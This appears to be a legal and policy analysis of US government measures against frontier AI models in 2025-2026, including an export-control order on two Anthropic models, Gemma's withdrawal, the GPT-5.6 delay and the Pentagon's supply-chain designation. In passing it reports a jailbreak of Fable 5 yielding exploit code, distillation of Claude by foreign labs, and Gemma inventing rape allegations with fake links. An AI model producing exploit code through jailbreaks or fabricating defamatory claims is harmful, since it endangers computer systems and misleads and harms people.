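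This explanation is partly persuasive, since one purpose of such rules is to catch goods that travel through third countries. However, the regulation refers to "specific exports", which is hard to read as covering every destination in the world. Nationality is also a poor guide to diversion, because a US citizen can pass a model's answers to a foreign service as easily as a Canadian can. The licensing procedure doesn't suit ordinary customers either. An applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and Anthropic would have had nothing to report for a Canadian software company. The bureau also starts from a presumption that it will refuse the application.

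The limit to named countries seems deliberate, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's parallel rule for ordinary military uses also lists its countries. Neither of the two grounds Lutnick cited makes up for the other's limits. Section 4817 can apply worldwide, but only to technology that the agencies have identified, while Section 744.22 requires no such identification but covers only a short list of countries.

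### What crosses the border when a model answers

Both grounds also require an export. Suppose a developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to review some code and gets text back. The developer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Under section 734.13 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, exports include shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a deemed export. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer runs. Under section 734.15, the Bureau's *Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone shares these in speech or writing.

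Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the regulations were designed for handing over an identifiable item, such as a file, and are awkward to apply to a service that anyone can call at any time. He asks whether the export is the weights, the act of answering or the capability. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possible targets of control: the weights, the dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model.

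### Controlling the weights

Export controls are easiest to defend when applied to a model's weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". Anthropic would be transmitting an item out of the country if it emailed the weights to a company in Shanghai or copied them to a data centre abroad.

Even here, the government would have to defend its position. Technology has to be information needed for some other item, and according to Mayer Brown, the letter does not identify that item. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, before anyone could have meant a system like Claude. Anthropic's foreign employees might also argue that weights are closer to object code than to technology, because a computer runs them and no person can read them. According to the essay in Harvard Law Review, access to weights probably does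 count as a release of technology. That seems the better view, since the weights contain nearly everything a rival would need.

A control on weights would mainly have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them, since ordinary users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that this could have denied access to some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce evidently came to see the problem, because its letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5. This theory can therefore justify a small part of the June order but not the loss of access for customers.

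### Controlling dangerous answers

The second theory treats the model's answers as the export. If Fable 5 writes working code to break into a controlled system, that code might count as technology, as information necessary to develop or use equipment for cyberattacks. The answer is clearly released, because the user receives it. Amazon's researchers provided a real example when they got exploit code from Fable 5.

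Most answers contain nothing of the kind, though. A control on dangerous answers would require Anthropic to keep exploit code from foreigners, but it would not apply to a translated menu. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that the safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein thinks the legality of a blanket ban on this theory depends on whether they could, which is disputed. If he is right, Anthropic's unpublished test results, and any the government has, would be the central evidence in court.

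Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter. He imposed the requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", without mentioning outputs or naming any controlled item that they would help someone build. The essay in Harvard Law Review adds that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it, so restricting the model because of what it might write amounts to controlling potential access to technology. The bureau has said that potential access is not a release.

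The legal test also affects how much weight Anthropic's comparison with weaker models deserves. Hoefer contrasts two approaches. A government could control only models that add to what adversaries can already do, or it could control any model with a sensitive capability. He sees merit in the second approach because a capability cannot be taken back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

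Each side could cite the 2018 Act. Agencies that identify an emerging technology must consider its development in other countries, and Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are "generally" less effective. This helps Anthropic, which said a Chinese model could find the same vulnerabilities and write the exploit code. But Congress also directed controls at core technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat", and officials could say this described Mythos regardless of what the weaker models could do.

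### Controlling any access

Only the third theory would cover everything in the order. It treats letting a foreigner use the model as an export, regardless of the model's output. To rely on this theory, the government would have had to argue against its own bureau's position.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies relied on these opinions widely and that all three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule that revised its definitions, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A developer in Toronto who gets a code review from Fable 5 learns almost nothing about how the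 model works.

The government's strongest counterargument is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted capabilities from Claude this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what the weights can do, selling answers may gradually transfer the technology.

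The essay in Harvard Law Review replies with the example of object code. An engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If this laborious reconstruction does not turn a program into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. The comparison works for foreigners inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending a program out of the country can be an export even in object code. For those users, the better reply is that Anthropic did not send a program.

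Distillation also involves an unusually large number of queries. The risk of distillation could justify limits on volume, or a ban on accounts that behave as if they were copying the model, but it does not explain why one question from a Canadian programmer should need a licence.

Commerce might also cite a clause in section 734.15 under which causing a release through "access information", such as a password or decryption key, needs the same authorisation as an export. But the clause applies only if there is a release, so it would cover a password to a file of source code but probably not a password to a chat window.

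Anthropic had another possible defence in section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this defence plausible. Fable 5 fits the exception awkwardly, because the public could use it but nobody received a copy. But the government needed each use to count as a release of the model, since otherwise there was no deemed export to control. On that reading, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public before the letter arrived, which strengthens the case that the model was published. Commerce could answer that the exception is meant for material people may freely pass on, which Anthropic's terms of use did not allow. Mythos 5 could not qualify in any case, because only selected partners had it.

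In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer from it that legislators thought the bureau lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but limited, since one chamber's vote is not law and Congress sometimes passes bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The advisory opinions are better evidence of what the law already covers, because they contain the bureau's interpretation of its own rules.

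### The free speech objection

In the 1990s, people who wanted to publish encryption software challenged export controls under the First Amendment. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, objected to needing a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California agreed with him, holding that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint. A prior restraint restricts speech before it occurs, and courts treat such restrictions with particular suspicion. The panel objected to the wide discretion the scheme gave officials and to its weak procedural safeguards. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* never became a binding precedent.

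*Junger v. Daley* carries more weight. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that national security could justify restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were valid.

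Lutnick's letter has several of the features that troubled the panel in *Bernstein*. Anthropic needed permission before the model could answer a foreigner, the requirement had no end date, and the letter gave Anthropic no clear standard to meet. But model output is a harder case than Bernstein's program, because Bernstein wrote his code and wanted to communicate something with it, whereas nobody at Anthropic writes Claude's individual answers. A challenger might do better to rely on users' interest in receiving information, or on Anthropic's choices in shaping how the model responds.

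Legion, the customer that sued, argued that Fable 5 was protected by US sanctions law, which forbids the government from blocking "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. The section that Lutnick invoked has its own version of this protection, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes the export regulations as lacking it. Under section 4817(b)(4) of the U.S. Code, Commerce may not use that subsection to control technology covered by the sanctions-law exemption. If a court accepted that a model or its answers are informational materials, Lutnick would lose his first ground and have to rely on the military-intelligence regulation alone.

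The government's best reply is that it was restricting a tool. Exploit code breaks into computers whatever its author meant to express, and *Junger* leaves room to regulate that function. This argument would strongly support a rule against giving exploit code to foreigners, but it is weaker support for an order that also stopped Fable 5 from drafting contracts.

### How a court might have seen it

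The government could still have won. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out that courts give the government wide leeway on national security. It adds that Amodei had weakened his company's position days before the order by writing in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment shows to be too dangerous. The essay could not give Commerce any power that Congress had withheld, but it would have made the government's concern look more reasonable. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger would therefore have had to show that Lutnick exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that he reasoned badly.

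Loveless gives an export lawyer's defence of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This is a good defence of acting quickly, but it does not show that access was an export, or that an emergency lasting a few days justified a rule with no end date.

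The letter is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own timetable. The executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models were advanced enough to count as "covered". Lutnick acted ten days later, almost certainly before any such threshold existed. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, but the letter did not become public until the next day, and he already doubted that remote use was an export. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter, concluded that the legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

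### The lawsuit and the House letter

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5. It is an American company, but its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and other statutes. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

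Legion was well placed to test the widest part of the order because its developers were citizens of an allied country, had not been publicly linked to military intelligence, and used the model only through the internet. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. Spencer Fane was Legion's law firm, so its criticism of the terms on which the models returned may not be impartial.

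An order that lasts 18 days is hard to challenge in court because the government can lift it before a judge rules. US courts sometimes hear such a case anyway if the same dispute is likely to recur and would again end too soon for review. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have supported an argument that the dispute was likely to recur, but a customer whose access had been restored had little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

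Congress had less success in getting an explanation. In a bipartisan letter of 18 June, published by Representative Liccardo's office, four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked him to name every legal authority he relied on and to say whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technology. The letter cited the wrong paragraph for the notice requirement, but the requirement exists. The members also asked what facts the military-intelligence finding was based on, what the criteria were for lifting the order, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

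On the day the answers were due, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, allowing some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce may have answered the members privately, but the matter remained unsettled in Congress. S&P Global reported that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the House hearing in mid-July that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Five senators were still asking about legal authority in August.

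Kessler told the July hearing that he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models. For now, he pointed to the executive order of 2 June, under which developers may choose to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

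Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route under existing law. Commerce could put models above a stated technical threshold into 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items without a permanent entry yet. Developers would know in advance which models the government considers dangerous, and the same licence requirement would apply to all of them. But listing the models would not make a reply to a Canadian's prompt an export. For that, Commerce would need a new definition of "release" that could withstand a court challenge, or a statute such as the Remote Access Security Act.

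## Requests without an order: Gemma in 2025 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

Lutnick relied on a contestable reading of export law to take Fable 5 offline, but officials have also got part of what they wanted from AI developers just by asking. In autumn 2025 Google took Gemma, an open-weight model, off one of its websites after a senator's letter. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks at the White House's request. Nobody publicly threatened either company with a penalty, but OpenAI had much more reason than Google to fear one. Under US law, how much reason a company has to fear a penalty can determine whether the request is lawful.

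### A senator's letter about Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models for software developers, who can download the weights or use a copy that Google hosts. On 29 October 2025 the Senate held a hearing on "jawboning", meaning informal pressure by officials on technology companies to silence people. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained there that Gemma had falsely claimed that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck was accused of child rape and that she had defended him. A Google vice-president replied that "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, were a known problem the company was working on.

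The next day Blackburn (2025) sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a second example. When someone asked Gemma whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, it made up an allegation from a 1987 election campaign and supplied links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. Her campaign was in 1998. She gave Google a week to explain the error, describe its safeguards against libel and political bias, and list what it would do to remove the false material. She ended with a broader demand: "Shut it down until you can control it." She cited no law requiring Google to do so and named no penalty.

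Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* reported that developers could still use the model through Google's API, which lets their software send it requests. Android Authority noted that Google did not directly address the letter in public. Google said on X that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended. Blackburn attributed the removal to her own demand.

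Both explanations may be true. The timing makes it hard to believe the letter had no effect, but Google's stated reason fits its decision to close the route casual users would take and leave the developers' routes open.

The weights stayed in circulation. In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google had acknowledged this in its reply to her, and that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though the figure probably counts downloads rather than people. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent accusations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google had chosen to release Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build. That is a fair criticism of the release, but Google could not repair copies on other people's machines.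 She now demanded that Google shut down its AI models "completely", and Google did not comply.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and chief executive Sam Altman held meetings at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

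Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration worked out how to test new models, according to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI delayed a release rather than withdrawing a model, although some early testers seem to have been cut off. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, later described on X the period after "we lost access to 5.6".

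The Axios source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had alleged a jailbreak of Fable 5, but nobody publicly alleged one of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports test results that partly support the comparison with Mythos. Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety policy. The government has not published its own assessment.

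The restrictions also covered Terra and Luna, the two cheaper versions. Including them is harder to justify, because OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as the company's previous model, GPT-5.5. The best argument for including them is that all three versions got considerably better at exploiting software when they had more time to reason.

On Friday 26 June OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies. Accounts of the government's part in choosing them differ. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman told staff in a memo the day before the preview opened that the administration would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it shared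 names and the government gave feedback. If a customer could not join without a favourable response, that feedback amounted to approval.

Lutnick also spoke to Altman that Wednesday. Axios's source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said he warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval from government agencies. Both accounts could easily describe the same conversation. Even in Axios's milder account, the Commerce Secretary told a company that he expected official approval for a product that did not legally need it.

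OpenAI complied, but wrote in its announcement that such a "government access process" should not "become the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, among others. The only reason it gave for complying was that this was the "strongest path to broader availability" in the coming weeks. OpenAI did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied.

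OpenAI had wanted to release GPT-5.6 in June, and without a list of the changes made since, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model any safer. Before the preview, OpenAI had already built several layers of safeguards, including classifiers that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. It had also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip. During the preview, outside experts kept attacking the model, and OpenAI looked at how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. On the day of the general release, Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. Those changes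 could have been substantial repairs or small adjustments to filters.

OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites Axios's report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that the administration had not given OpenAI a "green light" because OpenAI did not need one (*Scoop*, 2026, published on 8 July).

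### What the executive order of 2 June provides

The official was right about the law. President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out reading it as a licensing power. According to Axios, disagreement within the administration over how restrictive and mandatory the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

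The scheme is in section 3 and applies to a "covered frontier model". The order directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order contains no figure for computing power or test scores that a developer could use to check whether its model qualifies.

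Developers can then do three things, all by choice:

- They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
- They can work with the government to select "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last. GPT-5.6 went through roughly this sequence, with about a month of government previews and then two weeks with partners, although the agencies still had five weeks to design the scheme when the preview began. However, the order lets the developer decide whether to take part, whereas the White House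 approached OpenAI.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This only stops officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, so Lutnick could still send an export-control letter, as he did to Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so OpenAI could not sue officials for breaking the order if they made the voluntary scheme compulsory.

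Section 3 also does not cover models that the public already uses. It gives the government early access to a model and a say in who tries it first, but no procedure for asking a developer to fix or withdraw it after release.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies that attended have been relying largely on memory. CBS News' *White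 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework was still not public on 10 September.

The known details come from people at the briefings, mostly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One participant told Axios that the government was, in effect, telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to correct a serious problem.

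The framework excludes open-weight models, and officials may not use it to restrict one after release. It would therefore not have applied to Gemma, whatever its capabilities. Officials told the companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). An extension would make some sense, because nobody can recall the weights after release, so any review has to happen before then. But it would do little about Chinese models. A source told Axios that the scheme depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), which Chinese developers have little reason to care about.

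Secrecy is the easiest part of the framework to criticise. The order requires the benchmark to be classified, and publishing it could show attackers which skills worry the government most, but neither reason explains why the definitions, the list of reviewing agencies and the procedure for submitting a model should also be secret. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly described the months before the framework as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)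 reports that the accord six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary.

Later releases have caused less friction. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, should have been a harder case than GPT-5.6 because it is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber risk. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman nevertheless called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process" on 2 September, in an interview conducted by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Altman was unlikely to criticize the review in that setting, but OpenAI did release the model within days. The smoother review may mean that the framework works, or that OpenAI had learned what officials wanted.

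### When a request becomes coercion

US officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it to change, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce it into suppressing speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices that listed publications it considered unsuitable for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that the notices were unconstitutional despite their polite wording, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

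*National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, decided unanimously in 2024, concerned an official with real regulatory power. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. According to the NRA, she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing their legal violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that, if this was true, the NRA had a valid claim. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts commonly consider four things:

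- the official's wording and tone
- the official's power over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing

No single factor is decisive, and a threat can be implicit. The Court added that the more direct an official's authority is, the less free the recipient will feel to refuse.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, shows how hard it is to get a court to apply the test. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed their request for an injunction without deciding whether the pressure was coercive. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure, so the users could not show that officials had caused the removals or were likely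 to cause more soon.

### How free Google and OpenAI were to refuse

Blackburn's letter was probably lawful persuasion. Her wording was harsh, and "Shut it down" is an instruction, but a single senator cannot fine a company or close a product. She can question its executives at hearings and propose legislation, which needs many colleagues' votes. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court considered a similar letter, in which Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Amazon to stop promoting a book that she said contained misinformation about Covid-19. The court found that she was probably persuading and not coercing, partly because she could not punish Amazon on her own. Google's behaviour is further evidence that Blackburn's letter was not coercive, since the company kept Gemma available to developers and ignored the demand to shut down everything else.

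OpenAI's position was closer to that of the Rhode Island distributor. The two White House offices that made the request do not issue export licences, much as the commission could not prosecute. But Lutnick could require a licence with immediate effect, and he had used that power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 12 days before he spoke to Altman, so he did not need to mention it. It is not known whether he did, and no public account says he named a consequence for refusing.

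The most uncertain factor is how OpenAI understood the message. OpenAI has publicly described the arrangement as voluntary, and Altman later praised it. But the company said it complied because this was the best route to a wide release, which suggests it thought refusing would put the release at risk. That risk could have been an export order or merely worse relations with the White House. A court would probably let a coercion claim go forward if Altman testified that Lutnick had warned him as reported.

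Besides coercion, the claim requires that officials were trying to suppress speech, and Gemma is the stronger case on this point. Blackburn objected to what the model said about conservatives and accused Google of political bias. Defamation has little constitutional protection, but she wanted Google to withdraw the whole model, including everything true or harmless it might write. The officials in the GPT-5.6 case were worried about the model's ability to break into computers, and nobody has suggested that they disliked its opinions. Unless a court treated releasing a model as speech in itself, OpenAI would have needed another argument, such as that the officials had imposed a licence requirement that Congress never authorised. The government would answer, as the White House official did in July, that it had approved nothing because OpenAI needed no approval.

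Lutnick's call also has a reasonable defence. An official with a lawful power may usually tell a company that he is thinking of using it, and a company would normally prefer a phone call to an order. But this defence depends on whether Commerce had that power. If export law does not let Commerce stop foreigners from using a hosted model, hinting that it might do so was pressure to give up something the government could not lawfully take.

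### Why a company that complies seldom sues

OpenAI had little to gain from a lawsuit. The preview lasted 13 days, less time than a court would normally need to decide a significant question, and OpenAI got the release it wanted by complying. It would also need the same officials' cooperation for its next model, which was ready within two months. By early July, OpenAI could have won an injunction only by showing that officials were likely to coerce it again, which would have been hard because it had just described their dealings as collaborative.

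Complying also leaves a company with little evidence of coercion beyond a phone call and its own impression of what the caller meant. If it refuses, it finds out whether the official was bluffing, and it can challenge any penalty that follows. Damages are difficult to obtain as well. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune because it had not been clear enough under the law in 2018 that her conduct was unconstitutional.

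In all three Supreme Court cases, someone other than the company under pressure brought the suit. The publishers sued in *Bantam Books* while the distributor returned their books, the NRA sued while Lloyd's settled with the regulator, and users sued in *Murthy* while the platforms did not take part. The equivalent plaintiff here would be a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June and could not get it. That customer would have to prove that the government was the reason, but OpenAI had thought it might need a staggered release anyway. A Gemma user would have an even weaker case, because Google gave its own reason for the removal and anyone could still download the model.

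## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and other US powers

OpenAI did what the White House asked in June 2026, so no court examined the request. Four months earlier, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand to lift restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and the penalties that followed led to rulings from two courts. That demand was nearly the opposite of what officials later wanted for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

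### Two limits on military use

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

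In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both limits existed only in the contract. Once Claude Gov is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it off. It can only supply a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic therefore could not have withdrawn Claude Gov the way it later withdrew Fable 5.

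On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until 5 pm on Friday, 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it in court.

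Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours.

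On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

None of these measures took Claude away from the public, but they could still have seriously harmed Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and Anthropic estimated that it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue if the measures stood.

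### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, each with its own route to court, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It contested the one under 10 U.S.C. 3252 before Judge Rita Lin in California. The other was under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company can challenge a designation under that law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice.

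The laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may do such things to a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Lin blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that no milder measure would work, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis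 for telling contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic.

The Pentagon had reasons for concern. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty would be a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do, but it is weaker support for a claim of sabotage. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped this argument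 and said that a future update might be "poisoned". Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could poison an update.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

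Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training restrictions into it, and that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the law's procedure for hearing from the company first, but called the error harmless.

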